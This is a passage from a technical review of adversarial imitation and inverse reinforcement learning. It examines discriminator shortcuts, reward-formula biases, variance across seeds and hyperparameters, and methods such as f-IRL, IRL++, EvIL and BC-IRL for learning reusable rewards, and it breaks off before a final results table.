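Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has barely moved. If the discriminator can tell the demonstrator's early frames from the learner's, it must be using irrelevant details, and an extra training term makes it unlearn them. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks. The method can correct only for details visible in those early frames. The researchers scored only the learner policies, so the experiments don't show whether TRAIL's rewards could train a new policy.

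Another experiment used a reward of 1 for every demonstrated frame and 0 for every frame from the learner, which contains no information about which of the learner's actions are good. The learner still reached about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task, but scored less than 5 with the extra blocks. It could learn because its stored experience included the demonstrations. So on an easy task, a learner can score fairly well without a useful discriminator.

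Video backgrounds cause a similar problem. *SeMAIL* (2023) trained a simulated cheetah whose background differed from the one in the demonstrations. With an earlier method that kept the whole image, the discriminator's output for the learner was close to 0, so the learner got almost no useful signal. With a method that separates the cheetah from the background, the output was close to 0.5. This means the discriminator couldn't tell the learner from the demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the discriminator used the right features.

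The problem also occurs without images. Diwan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using Adversarial Motion Priors and 74 motion clips. They then froze the policy and retrained the discriminator, which soon separated the policy's movements from the clips almost perfectly. So even after long training, a detectable difference remains, though it may be too small to matter for walking. Diwan and colleagues consider it an open question why adversarial imitation works despite this.

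### Rewards that favor long or short episodes

A learner can also do well because of the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. The table shows the three common formulas, with $D$ near 1 meaning "probably the demonstrator".

| Discriminator output | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
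| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank individual actions in the same order, but their signs differ, which matters when episodes can end early. If the discriminator has learned nothing, it outputs 0.5 for everything. Without discounting, the total reward under $-\log(1-D)$ is then 693 for an episode of 1,000 steps and 69 for one of 100 steps, so the agent learns to survive. Under $\log D$ the totals are −693 and −69, so the agent learns to end the episode quickly.

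Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on Hopper in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5, the policy scored around 1,000 without using any demonstrations. This was about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioral cloning.

This affects retraining tests too, because a perfectly converged GAIL discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere. A new Hopper policy trained on its reward could get a third of the expert's score from the reward formula alone. Comparing its score with that of a policy trained on a constant reward would show whether this had happened.

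A reward that is never negative does harm in tasks where the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an environment in which the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose a learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The ideal discriminator for this learner outputs 0.5 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal and 0 for going back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns a total reward of 1.78 and the route with the detour earns 2.44, so the learner gets more reward for the detour than for copying the demonstrator.

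They found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. With $-\log(1-D)$, the learner failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

AIRL's formula, in the last column, can give rewards of either sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) claims that such formulas are unbiased and can overcome both problems. But the formula is neutral only when the discriminator's output is around 0.5. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognizes the learner, so its output is low, and an output of 0.1 gives the learner a reward of −2.2 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that learners then often end episodes early to avoid the penalty. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) similarly warns that in tasks that can end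 in several ways, heavy penalties may push the agent to end the episode without finishing the task.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by adding a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and learning its reward with the discriminator. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for this state as well, every episode has a discounted return of $0.69/(1-0.99)$, or about 69, however early it ends. The agent then has no reason to prolong or shorten an episode unless the demonstrations give it one.

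*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for formulas that convert the discriminator's output into a reward and help policies learn better. A formula found this way might improve the learner without making the discriminator's output more useful for training a new policy.

### Probing for known features

Recent work has tested discriminators for particular features. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applies GAIL to Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. The agent played poorly, although training looked healthy by the usual signs. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, where always predicting 50% gives 0.69, and its accuracy was 55–60%.

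The researchers then varied the distance between the peg and the ball and recorded the discriminator's raw output. The output fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), so the discriminator had learned that the expert typically stays close to the ball. The researchers suggest that such probes could replace some of the manual work of designing rewards, even when the discriminator is useless as a reward.

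The rank correlation of −1.0 shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and the outputs varied only within a narrow range. The paper also warns that the discriminator may separate the expert from the learner by the size of their actions alone, so the probe can't explain the poor play. The researchers knew to look for distance to the ball because it was part of the reward that had trained the expert. Finding a feature that nobody had thought of would be a harder test.

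*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a discriminator whose coefficients can be read directly. The paper describes each language model response with eight numbers, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 coefficients. But it can't detect differences between the human and the model that the eight numbers don't capture.

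Even readable coefficients depend on the current learner. If the language model is already as helpful as the human demonstrator, helpfulness doesn't distinguish the two, so its coefficient could be near zero however much the demonstrator cares about it. Similarly, a Klask discriminator may reward staying close to the ball mainly because the learner stays too far away.

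## How much do rewards vary across seeds and settings?

The published experiments don't give a good estimate of how much recovered rewards vary across seeds and settings. Researchers often repeat adversarial imitation several times and report how much the learner policy's score varies, but they rarely compare the rewards those runs produce. Readers can't infer the variation in rewards from the variation in scores, because runs with similar policy scores can produce very different rewards.

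Four things can change the reward at the end of an experiment:

- The seed. Two runs with the same code and settings still differ in their random choices. Several papers give the spread between seeds for learner policies, but hardly any give it for rewards.
- The stopping time. The reward keeps changing during a run, so the result depends on when the experimenter freezes it. A few experiments have tested this on the reward itself.
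- The hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the network size. There is a very large study of their effect on learner policies, and only small ones of their effect on rewards.
- The implementation. Two programs for the same algorithm can differ in many details. The evidence is mostly about learner policies, plus a few conflicting results on rewards.

### Seeds

Gleave and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for the EPIC distance between the AIRL rewards in PointMaze and the ground truth. On random transitions, the distance is between 0.570 and 0.574 for the state-only reward, and between 0.774 and 0.779 for the state-action reward. They estimated each distance with 30 seeds, each of which drew a new sample of transitions, so the intervals, like the nine retraining runs, show how precisely they measured one reward, not how much the reward would differ in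 another AIRL run.

They ran AIRL five times and kept only the run with the highest return. A better learner policy doesn't always come with a better reward, so the reward they kept could be typical of the five, or better or worse than most.

*f-IRL* gives standard deviations for learner policies' scores over three seeds, and some are large. On the simulated Ant with one demonstration, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning scored 3,179 ± 2,721, against the expert's 5,926. Two runs near 4,750 and one near zero would give these figures. With 16 demonstrations, the score was 4,785 ± 482. The standard deviations also include changes over the last 10% of training, so they mix the effects of the seed and the stopping time.

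New policies trained on the rewards from the one-demonstration runs reached 79% of the expert's return on average, while the learner policies had reached 54%. The paper gives only the average for the new policies, so the rewards may have been better than the learner policies suggested, or some may have been good and others useless.

Reporting only the best seed hides how much scores vary across seeds. In the damaged-ant test, new policies trained on rewards from the paper's own method scored 141.1 in the main results and 232.5 in an appendix, where the score is for the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations. The baselines' scores are the same in both tables. The gain may come partly from the extra demonstrations and partly from picking the best seed, but the two effects can't be separated.

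Fu and colleagues report averages over five runs for their imitation and transfer experiments, but no measure of spread. The average of 130.3 on the damaged ant could come from five mediocre rewards, or from two good ones and three bad ones.

### Stopping times

AIRL progresses less steadily in PointMaze than methods that learn rewards from labels or preferences, so stopping training a little earlier or later could leave a noticeably different reward. But each curve Gleave and colleagues plotted follows a single seed, and the shaded bands show only the uncertainty in measuring each saved reward. We can't tell whether other AIRL runs would be unsteady at the same points.

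AIRL also lacks a good signal for when to stop training. Gleave and colleagues stopped preference learning when its loss was barely improving, which makes sense because that loss measures how well the reward predicts the labeler's choices. AIRL's loss measures how well the discriminator tells the learner from the demonstrator. Once the two behave alike, the loss is about 0.69 even if the reward is badly wrong in states neither visits.

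Zhang and colleagues found no such instability in rewards saved late in much longer runs. Both results could be right if AIRL's reward is unstable early on and settles later. Testing this would require saving rewards throughout a long run and repeating the run with several seeds.

### Hyperparameters

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to study over 50 design choices. They used ten simulated robot tasks, eight with demonstrations from trained agents and two with human demonstrations. In the main experiment, they chose values for 43 settings at random for each of more than 250,000 agents. Varying the settings together, rather than one at a time, helps because the best value of one often depends on the others.

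For each value of a setting, the study reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents with that value. This is roughly the best score one could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. The score was the learner policy's ground-truth return, averaged over ten points during training, so it favors settings that lead to fast learning. The study did not evaluate the learned rewards, either by comparing them with the ground truth or by training new policies on them.

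Some of the choices that mattered for the learner policy have little to do with the discriminator:

- Normalizing the observations (rescaling each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) often had a larger effect than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. It improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.
- The discount was among the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well everywhere.
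- SAC and two other off-policy algorithms needed far fewer samples than PPO.
- Larger networks for estimating values did much better, but the size of the policy network hardly mattered.

A discriminator with a single hidden layer worked best on every task. Regularization, which keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate, was important mainly on the harder tasks, and its effect depended strongly on the learning rate. Without a regularizer, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Comparing regularizers at one ordinary learning rate would therefore have overstated how much they help.

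These rankings can't be carried over to rewards. For example, the shaping term $h$ in AIRL made little difference to the learner policy, but in theory it allows the reward term $g$ to recover the true reward, so leaving it out could ruin the reward without changing the imitation score. Orsini and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues introduced $h$ to make rewards transferable, not to speed up imitation. Similarly, SAC, an off-policy algorithm, imitated faster than PPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but its rewards transferred worse.

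On the four easiest tasks, the learner did very well with any of the regularizers or with none. Quite different discriminators can therefore support equally good imitation. Their outputs could vary widely on the states a beginner visits, and the imitation score would not reflect this.

The source of the demonstrations also changed the ranking of reward formulas. AIRL's formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, was best with demonstrations from trained agents, and $-\log(1-D)$ was best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suggest this is because, with an ideal discriminator, AIRL's formula gives an unlimited penalty for going to a state that the expert never visits, while the other formula's penalty is finite. The human demonstrations varied in length and the agent's episodes always had 200 steps, so the agent probably couldn't match the human's behavior exactly. Most retraining tests of adversarial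 rewards use demonstrations from trained agents, so their results may differ from those of tests on human data.

A few papers measure how hyperparameters affect the reward. McKinney and colleagues changed only the length of policy training and got better learner policies with worse rewards. In Sapora and colleagues' ablations on Ant, restarting the learner raised the correlation with the true reward from 0.14 to 0.63. Gleave and colleagues found that batch size and learning rate hardly mattered for regression on reward labels, and many combinations worked well. They did not run a similar search for AIRL and mostly used default settings.

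In real use, there is no ground-truth reward for choosing the settings. Orsini and colleagues could pick the best of thousands of agents because the simulator scored them, but someone learning a reward from human driving can't do this. A method that needs careful tuning may therefore perform much worse in practice than in papers. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in one common setup, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

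### Two implementations of AIRL

Fu and colleagues' AIRL learner reached about 81% of their expert's return on Ant using a state-action reward. *f-IRL* reports that a new implementation of AIRL with state-only rewards reached between 0% and 19% of the expert's return on four robots, even after "tremendous tuning". Fu and colleagues' state-only result is therefore a fairer comparison than the 81%.

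| | Fu and colleagues | *f-IRL* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy optimizer | Trust region policy optimization | SAC |
| Reward term | Linear in the state | Two-layer network, 256 units per layer |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 1, 4 or 16 |
| Expert's return on Ant | 1,538 | about 5,900 |
| State-only AIRL learner on Ant | 1,089 (71% of expert) | below zero |
| Expert's return on HalfCheetah | 1,811 | about 12,300 |
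| State-only AIRL learner on HalfCheetah | 892 (49% of expert) | about 2,300 (19% of expert) |

Unlucky seeds probably don't explain the failure. The new implementation scored about the same with 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations, and its standard deviations were small (84 to 176 on HalfCheetah).

Part of the gap comes from the two papers using different experts. On HalfCheetah, the AIRL learner that "failed" scored higher than Fu and colleagues' expert. The papers may have used different simulator versions and episode lengths, so the raw scores may not be comparable, but the second paper's expert was probably much harder to match. The difference in experts can't explain the near-zero scores on the other robots, where the learner apparently learned nothing useful.

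SAC is a plausible cause. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's discriminator, which has the policy's action probabilities built in, significantly hurt learning, mainly because it didn't work well with SAC. They attribute this to SAC being off-policy. The learner's action probabilities normally cancel out of AIRL's optimal $f$. If the discriminator trains on stored actions from older policies, they no longer cancel:

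$$f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) + \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} + \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, while $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{old}}$ describe the stored actions and states. The last term changes with every policy update, so $f$ has to keep adjusting to the policy.

In the example with one state and two actions, suppose the learner now chooses L 80% of the time, as the demonstrator does, but the stored actions are half L and half R. Then $f$ is 0.25 for L and −2.53 for R. A new maximum-entropy policy trained on this $f$ chooses L 94% of the time instead of 80%. Storing the probability each action had when the learner took it could reduce the error.

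One detail in *f-IRL* fits this explanation. HalfCheetah was the only robot on which AIRL learned anything, and also the only one with a store of 10,000 steps, which contains mostly recent behavior, rather than a million. However, the researchers tuned the size for each robot, so small stores presumably didn't help on the others.

SAC can't be the whole explanation either, because Zhang and colleagues' version of AIRL also used SAC and came close to the expert. They updated the policy several times after each discriminator update. The appendix of *f-IRL* describes training AIRL's policy and reward networks "once" for every 1,000 environment steps, and training another baseline for 100 iterations over the same period. Orsini and colleagues found that about one batch per environment step worked best for most batch sizes. If "once" means a single gradient step, AIRL got about a thousandth of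 that.

Neither paper varied these differences one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. It also isn't clear that an explanation of the learner's results would apply to the reward. The paper on the new implementation tested one AIRL reward by training new policies on it. On HalfCheetah, those policies ended at −3% of the expert's return, although the learner policy had reached 19%. The paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce Fu and colleagues' result on the damaged ant, so the 130.3 for AIRL in its comparison is Fu and colleagues' own figure.

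In the same experiments, f-MAX, another adversarial method, was also sensitive to settings. It worked on HalfCheetah only without observation normalization, but needed it on Ant, Hopper and Walker. This agrees with Orsini and colleagues' finding that normalization can help or hurt depending on the task.

### Separating bad rewards from unlucky retraining

An experiment could separate these sources of variation as follows:

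1. Choose the implementation, the settings and the stopping time in advance. Learn $K$ rewards from the same demonstrations, using $K$ seeds, and keep all of them.
2. Compute the EPIC distance between every pair of rewards, and between each reward and the ground truth, on one broad set of transitions.
3. Train $M$ new policies on each frozen reward and score them by the ground truth. Train some policies on the ground-truth reward too, as a control.
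4. Compare the variation between rewards with the variation among policies trained on the same reward.

The following numbers are invented to show how the last step works. Two methods each produce five rewards, and the experimenter trains three policies on each reward. The scores are percentages of what policies trained on the ground-truth reward achieve.

| Seed of the reward | Method X: new policies | Mean | Method Y: new policies | Mean |
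|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88, 92, 90 | 90 | 90, 88, 23 | 67 |
| 2 | 84, 90, 87 | 87 | 92, 86, 89 | 89 |
| 3 | 30, 42, 36 | 36 | 21, 90, 27 | 46 |
| 4 | 91, 85, 88 | 88 | 88, 25, 91 | 68 |
| 5 | 31, 34, 37 | 34 | 24, 87, 84 | 65 |

Both methods have an overall mean of 67. Let $B$ be the variance of the five means, and let $W$ be the average variance among the three policies that share a reward. Even if all the rewards were equally good, the means would differ by chance, with a variance of about $W/M$. So the variance due to the reward is approximately

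$$\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} \approx B - \frac{W}{M}.$$

For method X, $B$ is 855 and $W$ is 13.4, so the estimated variance between rewards is 851. The standard deviation due to the reward is about 29 points, and the one due to retraining is under 4. Three of the rewards are good and two are bad, and retraining hardly changes the results. For method Y, $B$ is 232.5 and $W$ is 1,115, so the formula gives −139. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate is zero, and there is no evidence in these data that the rewards differ. Retraining on any of them can fail.

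Method X needs a more reliable way to learn rewards, while method Y needs a better optimizer or a reward that is easier to learn from. The average of 67 doesn't reflect this difference. It is also misleading for method X, since none of its policies scored between 42 and 84.

The pairwise distances between rewards show whether bad runs fail in the same way, which returns can't show. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rewards 1, 2 and 4 from method X are within 0.09 of one another, and that rewards 3 and 5 are 0.07 apart but 0.60 from the other three. The method then has two typical outcomes, and the two bad runs, 3 and 5, fail in the same way. If rewards 3 and 5 were instead far from each other, the bad runs would be failing in different ways.

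Pairwise distances can also be computed when the true reward is unknown. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two rewards are 0.60 apart, at least one must be 0.30 or more from the true reward. Agreement proves much less, because several seeds of state-action AIRL could converge to the same advantage, with distances near zero between them, and all would fail when the dynamics changed.

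Rewards have to be compared on a broad set of transitions. Gleave and colleagues tried a deliberately bad set, in which the agent stays in a tiny square that excludes the goal. On that set, the reward fitted to true labels was 0.71 from the ground truth, the same distance as an unrelated reward, although it was 0.03 away on mixed transitions. Rewards from two seeds might look completely different on such a set and still train identical policies.

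Training many policies on one reward is a poor use of compute if the goal is to evaluate the method. With method X's variances, training nine policies on one reward gives an estimate of the method's average score with a standard error of about 29 points. Training one policy on each of nine rewards would reduce the standard error to about 10 points, but requires learning nine rewards. Separating the variation between rewards from the variation between policies trained on the same reward requires at least two policies per reward.

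The same design can measure variation across stopping times, hyperparameters and implementations. For stopping times, the experimenter would freeze several late rewards from each run and test them all. For the other two, they would repeat the whole procedure with each setting or program on the same demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues' results are a reason not to change one setting alone, because the others may need retuning.

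Very few papers report distances between rewards learned from different seeds, or separate the variance due to the reward from the variance due to retraining. Fu and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues, Orsini and colleagues and *f-IRL* do neither. McKinney and colleagues come closest. In HalfCheetah, they trained five new policies on each of ten rewards, but they had learned those rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations.

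Small tasks need only modest compute. Gleave and colleagues took a little over 16 minutes to train one policy for a million steps in their point-mass task. At that speed, the 15 policies for method X would take about four hours on one workstation, and 50 policies would take about 14. Learning the rewards would take additional time, and walking robots need several times as many steps per policy.

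## Which training changes make rewards reusable?

Some researchers train the policy further between reward updates, or give the reward network more varied behavior to learn from. Others learn from several tasks at once, change the objective of the reward update, or learn the reward without a learner policy. In most cases, the group that proposed the change also tested whether the learned reward could train a new policy, and the reward passed. Few other groups have repeated these tests. One that did so found that a reward could train new policies from the demonstrated starting points but not from new ones.

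### Matching how often the demonstrator visits each state

*f-IRL* follows the same loop as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning but corrects the reward differently. It compares state frequencies, $\rho_E(s)$ for the demonstrator and $\rho_\theta(s)$ for the policy, and tries to reduce the divergence between them, a number that is zero when the two distributions are equal. The paper derives an exact formula for how the divergence changes with the parameters of a state-only reward. For one common choice, the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, the reward's parameters should move in the direction

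$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\operatorname{cov}_{\tau}\Big(\sum_{t}\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\;\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big).$$

The covariance is over the policy's own trajectories $\tau$ of $T$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the randomness bonus. Each trajectory gets a total, which is high if the trajectory passes through states the policy visits too rarely. The update raises the reward of states that tend to occur in high-total trajectories and lowers the reward of states that tend to occur in low-total ones.

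For example, suppose the policy picks the dock or the hallway with equal probability at each step, and the demonstrator spends 80% of its steps in the dock. The frequency ratios are 1.6 for the dock and 0.4 for the hallway. A two-step trajectory has a total of 3.2 if both steps are in the dock, 2.0 if one is, and 0.8 if neither is. With $\alpha=1$, the dock's reward rises by 0.3 and the hallway's falls by 0.3. When the policy matches the demonstrator, every ratio is 1 and every trajectory has the same total, so the updates stop.

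The maximum-entropy update would be the same here, but the two updates differ when one state leads to another. For example, a doorway that the policy already visits often enough can still gain reward under the new formula if the trajectories through it reach states that the policy visits too rarely.

Early in training, the policy's trajectories may contain almost no states that the demonstrator visits, so the ratios give little guidance. The implementation therefore mixes ten policy trajectories with ten demonstrated ones, which biases the update until the policy and the demonstrator match.

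The retraining test used one demonstration and three seeds. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's return. The figures for the paper's own method are averages over its three versions, each of which uses a different divergence.

| Robot | *f-IRL*, learner | *f-IRL*, new policy | Maximum entropy, learner | Maximum entropy, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
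| Walker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

New policies did about as well as the learner policies, and better on Ant. AIRL's reward failed the same test on HalfCheetah (−0.03), but its learner had also imitated badly, so this result is weak evidence about AIRL rewards from successful runs.

The older maximum-entropy update produced rewards nearly as good as the new formula's, so the formula probably isn't what makes them reusable. The amount of experience between reward updates doesn't explain it either. The policy trains for ten episodes per update, at most 10,000 steps on these robots. Sapora and colleagues' learner collects about 20,000 steps per update, according to their listed settings, and their baseline's rewards failed the test. SAC does reuse old experience for many more gradient steps than PPO. The reward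 network also has a weight penalty, and its outputs stay between −10 and 10, which limits how high an accidental reward can be. The paper did not vary these choices one at a time.

On the damaged ant, the maximum-entropy reward again did about as well as the paper's own reward (145.5 against 141.1). The GAIL score reported with them, −29.9, seems to come from the wrong column of Fu and colleagues' results, since it is GAIL's score in their shifted maze. The ground-truth score, 315.5, is also identical to the one Fu and colleagues reported, although they used a different optimizer. So comparing 141.1 with 315.5 doesn't reliably show how much of the task the reward captured.

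### Buffers, ensembles and restarts

Sapora and colleagues start from GAIL and widen the range of behavior on which the discriminator trains. They call the result IRL++, and it makes these changes to the usual loop:

- A buffer keeps the trajectories of all past versions of the learner, and the discriminator trains on the whole buffer.
- Five learners train in parallel, each supplying data to its own discriminator. The reward for every learner is the average of the five discriminators.
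- From time to time the algorithm resets a learner to random weights. The probability of a reset falls linearly during training, so the final learners have time to match the expert.
- A penalty on the discriminator's weights discourages extreme outputs.

On Ant, they measured how these parts affect the correlation between the learned and true rewards on states that the learner visited. The table shows the mean correlation for one learner and for five.

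| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline with weight penalty | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Baseline with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All changes except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All changes except the weight penalty | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| All changes except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With five learners, resets alone do nearly as well as the full method, and removing them hurts far more than removing any other part. The parts' effects don't simply add up, since the buffer and the penalty together reach 0.25, less than the buffer alone. A larger reward network lowered the correlation in every version tested, so the baseline's network was not too small to represent the reward.

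The ablation doesn't include retraining, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about which part makes a reward usable. Sapora and colleagues did train new policies on the full method's reward. These policies beat those trained on the baseline's reward on all four robots, but progress was slow on Walker and Ant.

By Sapora and colleagues' listed settings, each learner takes about 50 million steps, as many as the expert's own training, so five learners would take about 250 million. They describe the extra interaction as minimal, and it would take little time in a fast simulator, but it would be impractical on a physical robot.

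### Evolving a shaping term

A correct reward can still take a long time to learn from, like the reward in the 1,000-cell corridor. Inverse reinforcement learning has no pressure to avoid this, because shaping changes the demonstrator's return and the learner's return by the same amount. Sapora and colleagues therefore search for a good potential $\Phi$ separately, after they have learned the reward. Their full method, EvIL, combines IRL++ with this search:

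1. Copy the network for $\Phi$ 64 times, and add different random noise to each copy's weights.
2. For each copy, train a policy from scratch on the learned reward plus the shaping term, and record the area under its learning curve.
3. Move the weights of $\Phi$ towards the noise that gave large areas, and repeat.

The potential was trained with an evolution strategy, which improves a network by trial and error instead of computing gradients through the whole training process. Using the expert's own value network as the potential would be simpler, but in tests it slowed training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid and helped only on Ant. The suggested explanation is that the value network is accurate only in states that an expert visits, while a beginner needs guidance in other states. The evolved potential sped up training on all four robots. On Hopper and Humanoid, the new policies matched or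 exceeded the expert.

The search takes the learned reward as given, so if that reward has an accidental peak, a good potential will lead new policies to it sooner.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With 64 copies and 300 generations, it trains 19,200 policies. (The paper's list of settings gives 600 generations, which would double the number.) For Hopper and Walker, it used only the first 20% of each training run, so the total is equivalent to about 3,800 full runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that this is impractical if the robot has to learn in the real world. They propose running the search in a simulator and then using the shaped reward on the real robot, where interaction is slow and risky.

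To imitate the gap between a simulator and reality, the EvIL paper retrained policies in changed versions of Hopper, Walker and Ant. In one test, the environment replaced the policy's action with a random one 5% of the time. The other test varied the sizes of the robots' limbs and the ranges of their joints, and averaged the results over ten variants of each robot. The EvIL reward trained better policies than the same reward without shaping, and both did better than behavioral cloning, which got much worse when the limbs changed.

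The changes were modest for Hopper, whose limb lengths varied by about 10% around the middle of their range. The ant's limb sizes varied more, from 0.05 to 0.11. Unlike disabling the ant's legs, none of these changes forces a new way of moving. The shaping theorem is also somewhat reassuring, because a potential from the wrong environment can slow training but can't change which policy is best.

### Learning from several tasks

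The reward Glazer and colleagues learned for a single robot-arm task could not train a new policy even on that task. They then trained on many tasks at once, with one policy per task and a single shared reward network $f$. Since the task rewards are known, $f$ has to capture what all the demonstrators share.

The first experiment varied the target within one task, for example the position of the drawer that the arm has to close. The training data consisted of 10,000 trajectories from each of five experts, each trained on a different target. New policies trained on the resulting reward came close to the desired speed on targets that had not appeared in training. The 50,000 trajectories were fewer than the 60,000 used earlier with a single target, so the improvement came from variety and not from the amount of data.

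However, the reward worked only within its own task. Each row in the table is the task that supplied the demonstrations, and each column is the task on which a new policy trained. The numbers are the speed of the arm's gripper as a share of the target speed.

| Reward learned on | Close drawer | Coffee button | Press button | Push back | Reach past wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
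| Coffee button | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Press button | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Push back | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Reach past wall | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

New policies reached 0.82 to 0.93 on the task that supplied the demonstrations and 0.20 to 0.50 on the others. In a separate test on another task, a policy trained only on the task reward reached about 0.40 of the target speed, so a reward from the wrong task was apparently no better than having no speed reward. The results for action size were similar, with 0.90 to 0.92 on the original task and 0.43 to 0.63 on the others, compared with about 0.52 without the learned reward.

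The true reward is the same in every task, so a network that had learned it would have transferred. But within one task, other rules fit the training data equally well. For instance, if the gripper always approaches the drawer from the same side, a network can tie the reward to the gripper's position. In another task, the gripper moves to positions the network wasn't trained on, so its output there is unreliable.

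In the final experiment, Glazer and colleagues used six tasks with five targets each and tested the reward on a task that was not among them.

| Reward used to train the policy | Speed (target 0.8) | Success with speed reward | Action size (target 3) | Success with action reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus true behavior reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
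| Task reward plus learned behavior reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Whole reward learned by AIRL on several tasks | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The last row shows how much the method relies on knowing the task rewards. The baseline in that row had to learn the whole reward and did badly, even though it also received demonstrations from the test task.

Training on many tasks makes the demonstrations more varied. It also makes the learners more varied, because 30 policies practice in different places, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Neither learned reward requires planning, so it is unknown whether the approach would work for a rule such as "don't knock over the vase on the way".

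### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

In maximum-entropy methods, the reward rises where the demonstrator goes and falls where only the learner goes. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that this favors rewards that are high along the demonstrated paths and uninformative elsewhere. Their alternative updates the reward so that the policy trained on it copies the demonstrator's actions more closely. Each round has two steps:

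1. Update the policy with one step of PPO on the current reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states. Then compute how a small change to the reward would have changed this difference, by differentiating through the policy update, and adjust the reward to reduce it.

Suppose a robot stands at position 2 on a line, where the demonstrator takes a step of +1. The learner's average step there is 0, but it randomly tried steps of +0.5 and −0.5. The policy update moves the average towards whichever step earned more. Raising the reward at position 2.5 or lowering it at 1.5 would have moved the average closer to +1, so the outer update does both, even if neither position appears in the demonstrations.

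Szot and colleagues tested rewards on a task in which a point moves in two dimensions to reach a goal in the center. They provided four demonstrations of five steps each, which together form an X. The table gives the squared distance to the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives results for new policies trained from starting points that did not overlap with the demonstrated ones.

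| Method | Learner policy | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| *f-IRL* | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning trained the best policy but recovered the worst reward. BC-IRL's reward was shaped like a bowl centered on the goal, so it gave useful guidance from anywhere. AIRL's reward was high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere.

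AIRL's reward was harder to learn from but not badly wrong. The new policies in the table trained for five million steps. When a new policy trained on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps from the new starting points, it came within 0.08 of the goal, because all the demonstrated paths led there and the reward was highest near it. The differences between methods are also uncertain, since the standard errors are 0.78 for AIRL's 0.53 and 0.62 for the exact maximum-entropy method's 0.36.

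The second test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its gripper within 10 centimeters of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 meters. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies on the frozen rewards with goals from larger cubes, and also tested the old policies in those cubes without further training. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds.

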